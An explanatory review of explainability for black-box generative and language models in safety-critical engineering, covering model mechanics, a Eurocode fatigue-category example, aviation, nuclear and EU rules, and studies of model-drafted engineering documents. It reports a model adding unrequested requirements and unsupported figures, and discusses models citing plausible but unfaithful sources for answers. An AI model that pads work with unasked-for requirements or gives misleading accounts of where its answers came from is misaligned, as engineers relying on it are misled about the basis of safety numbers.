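# Explainability of black-box AI models in safety-critical engineering decisions

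## Generative models in engineering and what counts as an explanation

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns from many examples to produce new content, such as text, program code or the geometry of a part. Engineers use one family of these models to generate shapes and designs, such as brackets, material microstructures and candidate molecules, and another, language models, to draft requirements, hazard analyses and calculations. Some of this work concerns aircraft, bridges and chemical plants, where a wrong number can kill people. Models of both families are black boxes, meaning that users can observe their inputs and outputs, but nobody can fully explain how a model reached a given output.

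### How the two families learn

Generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders were among the most common shape generators when Regenwetter, Nobari and Ahmed reviewed the field in *Deep Generative Models in Engineering Design* (2021). An adversarial network consists of two networks. A generator turns random numbers into candidate designs, a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real designs, and training the two against each other improves both. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder compresses a design into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the design from that list. Training penalises bad reconstructions. An engineer can then pick a list at random and decode it into a new design. Diffusion models, which Decardi-Nelson, Alshehri and colleagues describe for chemical engineers in *Generative AI and Process Systems Engineering* (2024), are trained by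 adding noise to real examples step by step until only noise remains, while the network learns to reverse the steps. To generate something new, the network starts from pure noise and applies the reversed steps.

All three methods learn what existing designs look like, which doesn't ensure that a new design will carry its load. Regenwetter and colleagues count modelling real performance among the field's basic difficulties. A common remedy is to give the network a required property, such as stiffness or drag, alongside each training design. The engineer can then adjust that property, but this doesn't explain why the network produced a particular design. An autoencoder represents each design as a short list of unlabelled numbers, and Decardi-Nelson and colleagues note that this makes it hard to tell which features matter. If a bracket comes out with a thin rib on one side, the network contains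 no rule about ribs that the designer could consult to find out why.

Generated shapes have an advantage over generated text because engineers can test them in a simulator, while no simulator exists for a paragraph of hazard analysis. An engineer can convert a bracket into a mesh and run a stress simulation to learn whether it holds, without knowing why the model added a rib. This is an independent check, a test of an output by a method or person that does not rely on the model or its explanation.

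Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Current models use the transformer architecture, which *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes in some detail. Its central operation is self-attention. Learned matrices turn each token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value, and the layer computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the length of a query. The layer scores how well each token's query matches the keys of the other tokens, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and outputs the average of the values weighted by those shares. A model stacks many such layers. Training runs the model over a very large body of text, compares its predicted next token with the real one, and adjusts its weights, the numbers in its matrices, to make the real one slightly more likely.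 A later stage uses human feedback on sample answers to adjust the model towards the kind of answer people want.

Because of this procedure, the model's knowledge has no page reference. If the training text contains an engineering standard, a lecture handout based on an older edition, and a forum post that misquotes both, each passage shifts the same weights by tiny amounts, as does text on unrelated subjects. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had 175 billion weights. No one weight holds a table from the standard, and ordinary training keeps no log of which document moved which weight. Someone who downloads the whole model therefore gets every weight but no record linking an answer to its sources. The model may print a reference next to its answer, but it generates both in the same way.

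A model's stored knowledge, also called parametric knowledge, is what it learned in training and holds in its weights. Supplied knowledge is what it receives at the time of use, such as a standard that the user pastes into the prompt or a passage that a search tool finds. Decardi-Nelson and colleagues recommend that process engineers use both, training models on specialist data for depth and supplying material in context for flexibility. Supplying the standard helps anyone who audits the work later, because it fixes which edition the model received. It does not show whether the model used that edition or its stored knowledge, which remains available alongside the document.

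### A calculation with sources and one without

In a conventional engineering calculation every number traces to a clause, a test or a formula. Metal fatigue makes a good illustration. Under repeated loading, cracks can grow at stresses that the steel would carry without trouble if the load were steady, and they like to start at welds. The European standard for this in steel structures is Eurocode 3 part 1-9, and BSI's *BS EN 1993-1-9:2005* (2005) is the British printing of its first edition. Its tables sort structural details into categories. The category number, C, is the stress range in megapascals (MPa) that serves as the detail's reference strength at 2 million load cycles. For a constant stress range S, and for lives of up to 5 million cycles, the standard sets S³ × N = C³ × 2,000,000, where N is the number of cycles the detail should survive. Rearranged, that is

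N = 2,000,000 × (C/S)³

A worked example in New Steel Construction (2018) gives about 524,000 cycles for the best category, 160, at a stress range of 250 MPa. The formula gives the same result.

Now an invented example. A fabricator welds a plate 70 mm long lengthwise onto the flange of a crane girder, and every lift puts the weld through a stress range of 60 MPa. An engineer working by hand gets a life of 3.31 million cycles, and each number in the calculation has an address:

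| Quantity | Value | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Stress range | 60 MPa | The crane's load, the girder's dimensions and an elastic stress analysis (clauses 4 and 5) |
| Detail category | 71 | The standard's table of weld attachments, row for lengths above 50 and up to 80 mm |
| Reference life | 2,000,000 cycles | Clause 7.1 |
| Exponent | 3 | Clause 7.1, slope of the strength curve up to 5 million cycles |

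The 71 can be traced further back, to fatigue tests. A note in the standard says that a category must be based on at least ten data points and set at the strength at which 95% of specimens should survive 2 million cycles, at a confidence level of 75%. In *Analysis of fatigue test data to reassess EN 1993-1-9 detail categories*, Bartsch, Drebenstedt and colleagues (2020) gathered about 22,000 individual results from over 400 primary sources. They found that the data behind the original tables were incomplete and often decades old. For 184 tests on automatic longitudinal welds, nobody had clearly documented whether the welder stopped and restarted, which determines whether the weld belongs in category 112 or 125.

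The conventional chain has weak links too, but the difference is that someone can trace it and find them. Bartsch and colleagues did this for manual longitudinal welds, calculated a strength of 119 MPa, and concluded that the detail could move up from category 100 to category 112.

Suppose the engineer asks a language model about the crane girder instead. It gives the correct formula, a category of 80, and a life of 4.74 million cycles. The arithmetic is right in both calculations, but the life from the language model is 43% too long. At 300 lifts a day, that is about 43 years of service instead of 30. A real design would also divide the category by a safety factor of between 1.00 and 1.35, depending on the assessment method and the consequences of failure. This would shorten both lives, but the second would still be 43% too long because the error depends only on the ratio (80/71)³.

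The 80 could have come from several places. The same table assigns 80 to lengthwise attachments of up to 50 mm, one row above the correct one, and to short attachments that run across the stress. The table for load-carrying joints also contains an 80. Two editions of the tables are in circulation, because BSI's *Eurocode 3* (2025) is the British version of a new edition with updated and extended category tables, while the old edition remains applicable in the United Kingdom until 30 March 2028. (The British committees voted against the new edition, partly because they considered its weld quality requirements inadequate for some of the higher categories.) Slides from the Joint Research Centre's *The second generation Eurocodes* (2025) list fillet welds and bolted joints among the details whose categories changed, and a draft amendment, CEN's *EN 1993-1-9:2025/prA1:2026* (2026), concerns the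 categories of stainless steel bolts. Any of these tables could be in the training data, as could textbooks and slide decks that copied them incorrectly.

For a single weld, the engineer can open the standard, find 71 and correct the sheet, which is better than any explanation. But a crane runway or a bridge has hundreds of details, and the engineer needs to know which table the model used, because the cause of one error determines which other results to distrust. If the model took the row for shorter attachments, the trouble is probably confined to details near a length limit. If it drew on another edition, every category on the sheet is suspect. If the 80 is a blend of half a dozen bad copies, there is no pattern to look for, and someone has to redo the whole sheet.

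### Explainable to whom, about what

The explainability this engineer needs is the ability to give a particular person usable and reliable information about how a system produced its result. The emphasis on a particular person comes from requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system must do. In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) reviewed 229 publications and discussed the question with philosophers and psychologists. They concluded that a system is explainable only with respect to a given aspect, addressee and context, and only if there is an explainer whose information enables that addressee to understand that aspect in that context. The aspect might be the system's internals, its behaviour, its accuracy or its knowledge about the world, and a system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

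*Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (Shah, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition to AI tools that turn written requirements into design diagrams. The addressee is the requirements engineer, the aspect is why the tool generated a specific diagram, and the context is the project and the regulations it falls under. The definition also fits the crane girder. The addressee is the engineer who signs the calculation, the aspect is the origin of the category, and the context is a structure that people work beneath. Even an accurate lecture on self-attention would not explain to this engineer where the category came from.

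Explainability has no settled definition. Regulators use their own wordings, and *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) still finds no universally applicable one. Under its proposed definition, a single explanation need only contribute to understanding, and the explaining system can be different from the system it explains. The definition would also require correctness, which is the most important addition for safety work. Chazette and colleagues say their definition has the advantage that researchers can measure understanding with questionnaires and usability tests, but a questionnaire may not reliably distinguish someone who understands from someone who has accepted a convincing but wrong explanation.

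The research literature distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which report what actually produced the output. An explanation can be either one without being the other. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates this with a fictional system that claims to highlight the words behind a model's answer. It actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though every highlight is false as an account of how the model worked. Improved decisions are valuable, but they aren't evidence that an explanation is faithful.

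An expert also cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation matches the model's workings. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also doubt that a strictly faithful explanation is attainable, because any explanation simplifies and so loses something. They call instead for a graded standard, under which a method could count as faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

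The available techniques, called interpretability methods, are used to find out what in the input, the training data or the network's internals produced an output. Researchers use the terms loosely. Atakishiyev and colleagues report that "interpretability" traditionally meant how far a person can understand a model's workings as they stand, which suits simple models such as a small decision tree, while "explainability" meant using secondary methods to account for complex models. They still call the study of language models' inner workings "mechanistic interpretability". Jacovi and Goldberg treat the two words as synonyms. A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces after training. Input attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, is usually post-hoc. Language models can also write out steps before or with an answer, and these steps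 are called stated reasoning, or chain of thought.

Some researchers would avoid post-hoc methods altogether and build models that are interpretable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "interpretable by design" is itself a claim that needs testing. They give the example of attention weights, which researchers had treated as a ready-made explanation of a network's output until later experiments cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

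Suppose the model in the crane example adds a line attributing its 80 to the table of weld attachments in Eurocode 3 part 1-9. The line is highly plausible, because this is the right table and it contains an 80. A faithful explanation would be more awkward but far more useful, for instance that the 80 came from the row for attachments of up to 50 mm, which this plate exceeds. The model could also give the correct 71 with an invented source, and its answer for the next weld might then be wrong. Researchers have not yet settled how to tell these cases apart. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, whose results can vary by task and model. For the crane girder, one fairly direct proxy is to change the category in the supplied table and see whether the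 answer changes.

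## What regulators and standards require

Aviation has the most detailed official guidance on explaining machine learning, although none of it is binding yet. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in March 2024. The paper sets out what the agency expects to ask of companies seeking approval for systems such as a landing aid that reads camera images or a tool that predicts how fast an aircraft will climb.

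Conventional aircraft software doesn't need a separate explainability requirement because DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, already requires developers to trace each requirement down to the source code and back up again. As *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out, nobody can do this for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from the training process and the weights, and the requirements document specifies neither. The paper also argues that neural networks break the standard's assumption of deterministic behaviour, but this is less convincing, since a network with frozen weights can return the same output for the same input every time.

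EASA would fill the gap mainly with learning assurance, its term for evidence that the training data were suitable, that the developers found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well on data it has not seen. The agency considers explainability impractical without this evidence. It acknowledges that the evidence may not make the inner design of a complex model transparent enough, and its explainability objectives address this lack of transparency.

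### EASA's two audiences

EASA defines AI explainability as the capability to give a person "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with the appropriate level of detail and timing. Like the definition by Chazette and colleagues, it depends on who receives the explanation. Timing is included because a pilot may have only seconds to read an explanation.

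EASA divides the people who need explanations into two groups. Developers, certification authorities and accident investigators need development and post-operations explainability, which is a detailed view of how the system works internally. They use it to establish causal links between input and output, find where the model performs poorly, and explain its errors. Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need operational explainability, which is information suited to their task. Neither group neatly fits the engineer with the crane girder, who uses the model's output as a pilot would but wants to know how an error arose, as an investigator would.

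Nineteen objectives follow, nine of them for developers, certifiers and investigators. A company should list everyone other than end users who needs explanations (EXP-01), identify what each group needs (EXP-02), and document the methods that will provide it (EXP-03). The explanations should at least strengthen the link between input and output, help detect leftover bias, and support the case that the model has no unintended behaviours.

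For EXP-03, EASA distinguishes explanations of the whole model from explanations of a single output. Its examples include finding the inputs that most strongly activate parts of the network, for the whole model, and saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the result, for a single output. The agency calls these examples illustrative and notes that they apply particularly to networks that process images. It gives no equivalent examples for language models, because Issue 2 concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled data, and leaves generative language models for later.

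The remaining six objectives in this group require little insight into the model. The system should indicate the level of confidence in an output (EXP-04) and monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits (EXP-05 to EXP-07). The company should make sure the monitoring results are recorded (EXP-08), along with the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards (EXP-09). After an accident, investigators should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, and airborne systems need a crashworthy memory for this.

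A design office could easily adopt the recording rule by logging every prompt, supplied document and answer, though the log would not show how the model used the prompts and documents. The monitoring rule is harder to adopt. EASA asks a company to specify the operating conditions in which it guarantees performance, including the ranges and distribution of input values. For a landing camera, these might include visibility and the angle of approach. The permitted range for a free-text question about a weld is much less clear.

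### What an end user should receive

EASA's ten operational objectives start with individual outputs. For each output that matters to a task, the company should identify what needs explaining (EXP-10) and present the explanation clearly and unambiguously (EXP-11). The explanation must also be relevant, meaning that the person receiving it can use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12).

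The agency lists six things such an explanation might contain, including the goal of the action, the assumptions and context behind the training, the weight given to each factor, and the sources of the data the system used. To illustrate the last, it gives the example of two pilots assessing the weather in a cockpit. Their data can come from the airline's operations staff, radar or elsewhere, and values and confidence may differ between sources, so both pilots need to know that they are using the same one.

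This is close to the crane girder question, where the engineer wants to know which table the 80 came from. But the list only gives examples, so a company could satisfy EXP-12 without naming sources. The weather example also assumes that the data arrive through separate channels that a system can label. A standard supplied in the prompt arrives that way, but knowledge stored in the model does not.

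Several EASA objectives cover the detail and timing of explanations. The level of detail should suit the task, the situation and the user's expertise (EXP-13), and users should be able to adjust it where the system allows (EXP-14). Companies should decide when explanations appear (EXP-15) and let users request more (EXP-16). For instance, if an AI system could lower the undercarriage, the crew would need to know beforehand, because the action changes how the aircraft performs. In a time-critical situation, however, the agency sees no benefit in a real-time explanation. It relies on training to give pilots some of the understanding in advance, which it calls latent explainability. Timing is a much smaller obstacle in design work, because an engineer has time to read a long explanation and check it against a standard.

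The treatment of trust in EXP-13 is questionable. EASA observes that a user who trusts the system might accept a less detailed explanation, and it includes general trust among the factors that should set the level of detail. If a company followed this literally, users would get the least information from the systems they trusted most, including any they trusted because those systems had been right on easy cases. EASA is more careful elsewhere, noting that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not increase trust, and that explainability is only one of several things that can increase it.

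EXP-17 is the objective that matters most for whether an explanation is faithful. Under it, the company should ensure that the explanation of each output relevant to the task is valid. EASA gives no anticipated means of compliance for this one-sentence objective, but it provides about a page of advice for EXP-12 and EXP-13. A company can therefore learn from the concept paper how detailed an explanation should be, but not how to show that it is true.

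The last two objectives also concern monitoring. Training should cover what to do when the system reports low confidence or unfamiliar conditions (EXP-18), and users should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them (EXP-19).

### Limits on what machine learning may do

Aviation engineers grade aircraft equipment from level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where failure has no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept supervised learning only if no AI component contains items at level A or B, or at the equivalent levels in air traffic management. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled data, it will accept only level D.

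EASA gives two reasons for the refusal. It has limited operational experience with the guidance, and ways of meeting some of the hardest objectives are not yet available. For unsupervised learning, it names one such objective, which concerns bounds on how well a model generalises to new data. A better explanation method would therefore not be enough on its own to lift the refusal. EASA says it will revisit the limits as experience grows.

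EASA also acknowledges that "we may not always be able to open the 'AI black box'", and that a company may then have to deal with the remaining risk in some other way. Under this approach, a system can gain approval even if no one fully understands it, provided that its role is limited and other safeguards cover what remains unknown.

The part of the concept paper closest to engineering calculation covers surrogate models, which learn to imitate a slower, more detailed simulation. Aircraft engineers use them for work such as structural dynamics and engine performance. All the usual learning-assurance objectives apply, along with two more. The company should establish how accurate the original simulation is (SU-01). It should also document and reduce the uncertainty the surrogate adds (SU-02), because a model trained on a simulation is, in EASA's words, "another step away from reality". If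 the surrogate replaces the simulation entirely, its accuracy should match the simulation's credibility, or the company should compensate for the difference.

Neither of the added objectives requires an explanation of why a surrogate model produced a particular number. That is reasonable, because engineers can check the number by running the original simulation. Similarly, they can check a weld's fatigue category against the printed standard.

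### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

The guidance is turning into regulation, according to a paper EASA (2026) wrote for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA drew up in response to the EU's AI Act. The regulatory team of the training company CAE, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, says EASA has written general requirements for all areas of aviation instead of amending the existing rules for each. The new requirements cover supervised and unsupervised learning.

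The limits in the concept paper broadly carry over. EASA told Halldale that it would initially cap the criticality of AI systems, and that certified systems may not keep learning in service. Developers would have to retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change. This also helps with explanation, since investigators can examine the version that was running when something went wrong. EASA says operational explainability is meant to ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely, which is a more modest aim than showing them how the system reached a result.

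The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, and that calling a system "AI" is no reason to accept a lower level of understanding. The association has a point, because the rest of the aircraft has to meet that standard. Taken literally, though, its rule would exclude most deep neural networks, even from tasks where a wrong output does little harm and the crew can easily spot it. EASA's approach accepts some opacity in order to allow such uses.

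The proposal is not yet law. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

On 3 June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts; and advanced automation, where the human user may be at a remote location or absent. EASA still lists the document as a proposal.

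*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the new issue's opening chapters, reports that the issue also covers large language models. The issue would allow off-the-shelf models under strict limits on criticality, and it keeps the split between operational and development explainability. EASA now presents the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. A company that cannot trace an output to a requirement can at least show that the output arose in conditions for which it had tested the system. This proxy is weak for engineering questions. A question about a 70 mm attachment could lie well within a language model's declared conditions, and the model could still take its answer from the wrong row.

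*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* also describes how EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Issue 2 had ruled out any reduction for items within an AI component.

Companies will also need an industry standard that tells them how to comply. EUROCAE and SAE are jointly writing one, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* calls it the first dedicated aviation standard for governing AI, and in June 2026 gave December as the target date. EASA said in Issue 2 that it would draw partly on their work to complete its means of compliance, so the standard is one place where a method for EXP-17 could appear.

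### Nuclear regulators rely on containment

Nuclear regulators in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States put less weight on explanations. Their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), sets out shared principles, which they state are neither requirements nor guidance. They start from the premise that many modern AI systems are black boxes, whereas reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits they work with and readily notice when one malfunctions. If an AI system fails, the cause will probably be hard to determine, because it is not currently feasible to interpret how its output relates to its inputs.

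CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC know of no method for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail. They also believe that testing alone cannot provide significant assurance, because most AI systems have far too many internal states to test.

The regulators therefore recommend relying on the system around the AI for safety. They advise engineers to use the simplest technology that will do the job, which may mean no AI. If engineers do use AI, conventional equipment can restrict its inputs and outputs. If every output that gets through is safe, nobody needs to know why the model chose one over another. The regulators also favour dividing an AI system into small modules with defined functions, because large monolithic models are difficult to examine, explain or diagnose.

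Output limits work well for a valve that must stay within a certain range, but less well for engineering documents, where a wrong answer often looks like a permissible one. A filter that accepted only the fatigue categories listed in Eurocode 3 would accept an incorrect 80, because 80 is a listed category. To catch the error, the filter would need the length of the attachment and the table row that applies to it, so it would have to do the look-up itself.

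The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) sort AI uses by the significance of a failure and by the system's autonomy. Tools that help to design or maintain safety systems belong to the category where failure could be serious but people can verify the output before acting on it. The regulators call for a robust verification process for any output from these tools, because an unnoticed error could significantly affect safety. They contrast these tools with AI-optimised control and protection algorithms, whose output people may not have time to check. They also warn that people who come to assume the machine is always right will in effect skip the verification.

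The US regulator, NRC, has more recently worked on applying its existing rules to AI. In an assessment published in October 2024, its staff examined the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found them generally sufficient for AI, though clarification might help in some areas. NRC describes the assessment on a web page last reviewed on 5 November 2026, where "SI", for super intelligence, has largely replaced "AI". The agency is also working with French and German organisations on language processing for nuclear oversight. The American part of this work is classifying written event reports, and experts keep the final judgment.

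### The EU's AI Act

Of these texts, only the AI Act is already law, and its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Article 13 requires providers to make such systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's features for providing information relevant to explaining its output.

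Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Neither article gives these people a right to see how a network arrived at an output, and a provider could comply in large part with good documentation, sensible training and a working stop button. Aviation comes under these requirements indirectly, through the specifications EASA has proposed. Waller relates the agency's ethics objectives to both articles in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

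Article 86 creates a right to an explanation, but the 2024 text of the Act excludes critical infrastructure from it. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision significantly affects someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person, such as an applicant refused a bank loan, can ask for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The exception is point 2 of the annex, which covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A household that lost its heating because of an AI safety component therefore could not demand an explanation under this article.

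The exception makes little difference to engineers, because the right belongs to the person affected by a decision, not to a designer who wants to know where a fatigue category came from. A general language model that drafts a calculation is also probably not a high-risk system, since it does not operate infrastructure and is not a safety component of a regulated product.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, changed the dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the duties for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those for AI in regulated products. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists critical infrastructure among the areas with the earlier date.

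Since 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, Article 50(2) has required providers of generative systems that were on the market before August to mark synthetic content, including text, in a machine-readable way. A reviewer can use the mark to identify a machine-written hazard analysis, but not to find out what information the machine used.

### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with systems that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as an emergency shutdown. In January 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. It treats the degree of transparency and explainability as one of several properties that affect risk, along with the level of automation and the maturity of the technology. It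 also distinguishes AI that runs inside a safety system from AI used only to develop one. A language model in a design office belongs to the second group.

ISO and IEC started work on a technical specification, TS 22440, to turn this material into requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the car industry's existing safety standards to AI.

### Who must be able to understand what

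Insight into a model means knowing something about how its internal processing turned an input into an output. Usable information covers the model's purpose, limits, confidence and inputs, and a company can provide all of it without understanding that processing. EASA comes closest to requiring insight, mainly for developers, certifiers and investigators. Usable information would be enough for most other readers. Nobody listed in the table has a firm right to learn which stored knowledge produced an answer.

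| Text | Who must understand | What they must be able to understand | Insight or usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 2, development and post-operations (guidance) | Developers, certifiers, investigators | How inputs relate to outputs, leftover bias, unintended behaviour, the course of events before an accident | Insight as far as practicable, plus records |
| EASA, Issue 2, operational (guidance) | Pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers | Whether an output is appropriate, how confident the system is, when conditions are unsafe | Usable information, which must be valid; reasoning and sources are optional examples |
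| NPA 2025-07, as EASA described it to Halldale (proposal) | Operators | The system's limitations and when to intervene | Usable information |
| CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC (principles only) | Users, developers, regulators | How the AI can fail and why the whole system remains safe | Usable information, with containment in place of insight |
| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Deployers | How to interpret the output and use it appropriately | Usable information |
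| AI Act, Article 14 (same dates) | People overseeing the system | Its capacities and limitations, and how to override it | Usable information |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision, except in critical infrastructure | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Usable information |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (report without requirements) | Safety engineers | How far transparency and explainability affect risk | Neither required |

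## Evidence from engineering work: expert comparisons and interviews

Engineers already use language models to draft safety documents and designs. Researchers have compared these drafts with experts' work and have interviewed some of the engineers who use the tools. The comparisons mostly measure errors. Opacity adds to the harm when an engineer can't tell whether an output is wrong, or can't justify a correct one to an inspector.

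### Output that resembles expert work

*Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) compared text written by language models with the documents for Bulldog, a fictional unmanned ground vehicle that detects and neutralises landmines. Faculty at the US Defense Acquisition University devised Bulldog to teach systems engineering, the discipline of defining a complex system and coordinating work on its parts. The researchers divided the documents into 52 passages of a paragraph or two, wrote a prompt for each, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude write their own versions.

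Topcu and colleagues compared the AI-written passages with the expert ones using MAUVE, an algorithm that scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. With general prompts, all three models scored practically zero, and more specific prompts barely helped. A third version of the prompts raised the scores to 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.99 for Claude. The researchers conclude that state-of-the-art algorithms cannot distinguish passages written by carefully prompted AI from those written by experts.

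That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. It rests on a single algorithm, which needs at least 50 passages and preferably well over 100. The most important change in the third version was a limit on length, such as "no more than four sentences". If a length limit can move the score from 0 to 0.99, the score depends heavily on form. Topcu and colleagues stress that MAUVE measures similarity and is little evidence of quality.

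They therefore compared the highest-scoring set, Claude's, with the originals. Two people independently coded the differences, a third combined their findings, and the group identified three failure modes.

**Premature requirements definition** means setting requirements when the document should only describe needs. When asked for an environmental attribute, Claude required the vehicle to work from −20 to +60 °C, in sandstorms and in "adverse weather". The experts had only required it to comply with environmental law. Claude's temperatures were not in the prompt, and it cited no standard or analysis for them, although the researchers acknowledge that the prompt was vague, and it could reasonably be read as asking about weather. More than half of the answers to 35 similar prompts contained unsupported "shall" statements.

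**Unsubstantiated estimates** are numbers with no analysis behind them. The experts allowed at most $0.6 million per vehicle, while Claude allowed $383 million, more than the price of an F-35 fighter. For the total cost of owning the fleet, the experts allowed $3.5 billion and Claude $25 million, so Claude's limit for one vehicle was 15 times its limit for the whole fleet. This contradiction is less surprising because the researchers ran each prompt separately. Both of Claude's answers followed the format an expert would use, including the type of dollars and a short rationale.

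**Propensity to overspecify** means adding requirements that nobody asked for. To protect troops, the experts asked for a better than 95% probability of detecting mines. Claude asked for a vehicle that would limit losses of soldiers, civilians, infrastructure and information from enemy attack, accidents, disease and natural disasters, a requirement that no test could verify.

A reviewer will probably notice a $383 million vehicle. The temperature range is harder to judge because it could come from a military standard, another vehicle's specification or no particular source. Topcu and colleagues had the same difficulty explaining the failures. They suggest that the model uses phrases from the prompt to search its training data for similar documents. This is a guess and probably gets the mechanism wrong, because a model working from stored knowledge has no documents to search.

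The study used one set of documents and ran each prompt once, and the coders knew they were reading AI output. The models are several generations old. The study is better evidence of what a reviewer should look for than of how often current models fail.

Similarity is an equally poor guide to whether a generated shape works. MAUVE is built on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which researchers also use to compare generated designs with past ones. For a finite set of designs, it is

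D = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

where P(x) is the share of design x among the generated designs and Q(x) is its share among the past ones. The result is zero when the two collections have the same distribution. Loads and stresses do not enter the formula, so a generator can score well with designs that break.

*Beyond Statistical Similarity* (Regenwetter, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two bicycle frames. By most distance measures, they would be the most similar pair in a dataset of thousands. But one has a small gap in its geometry, and under the same load their deflections differ by a factor of more than 100.

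The researchers then trained three adversarial networks on about 4,000 valid frames, each described by 37 variables and ten structural performance values. The first, an ordinary network, learned only to imitate the frames. The second was also rewarded for performance and variety. The third had performance targets and a classifier that steered it away from invalid frames. The ordinary network matched past designs best but scored lowest on every measure of performance. The network with targets scored highest on performance, although many of its frames differed considerably from past designs.

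An engineer can check a bicycle frame by simulation, but the Bulldog documents can't be tested that way, so the researchers had to compare them line by line with an expert version. An engineer who asks a model for a first draft has no expert version to compare it with.

### Hazard analysis with language models

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats the system as controllers that issue commands. For each command, analysts consider what happens if it is missing, comes when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, lasts too long, or stops too soon. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works through a plant section by section and considers deviations such as more flow, less flow or no flow. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part can fail and scores each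 failure for severity, frequency and ease of detection.

Diemert and Weber (2023) ran one of the first trials with ChatGPT. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, they asked it 78 STPA questions about three versions of a water heater. It gave something correct and useful in 64% of its answers and something incorrect in 59%. Quality fell as the heater became more complex. The average number of useful words per answer dropped from 70 for the simplest version to about 33 for the most complex, while the number of incorrect words rose from about 16 to 42.

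One of ChatGPT's answers in this trial was correct but included faulty reasoning. Diemert and Weber asked whether opening the inflow valve too early could make the outflowing water exceed 90 °C. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but wrongly added that the valve does not affect the temperature of the outflowing water. Opening the valve lets in water that cools the tank. An analyst who accepted ChatGPT's reasoning could overlook the opposite hazard, in which the valve stays shut and no cold water enters the tank.

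Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared analyses made with ChatGPT against published expert analyses of an automatic emergency brake and an electricity management system. ChatGPT was inadequate on its own, but human analysts who worked with it through repeated exchanges could do better than experts alone. Prompts tailored to STPA made the results more relevant but less comprehensive, which is a drawback when searching for hazards.

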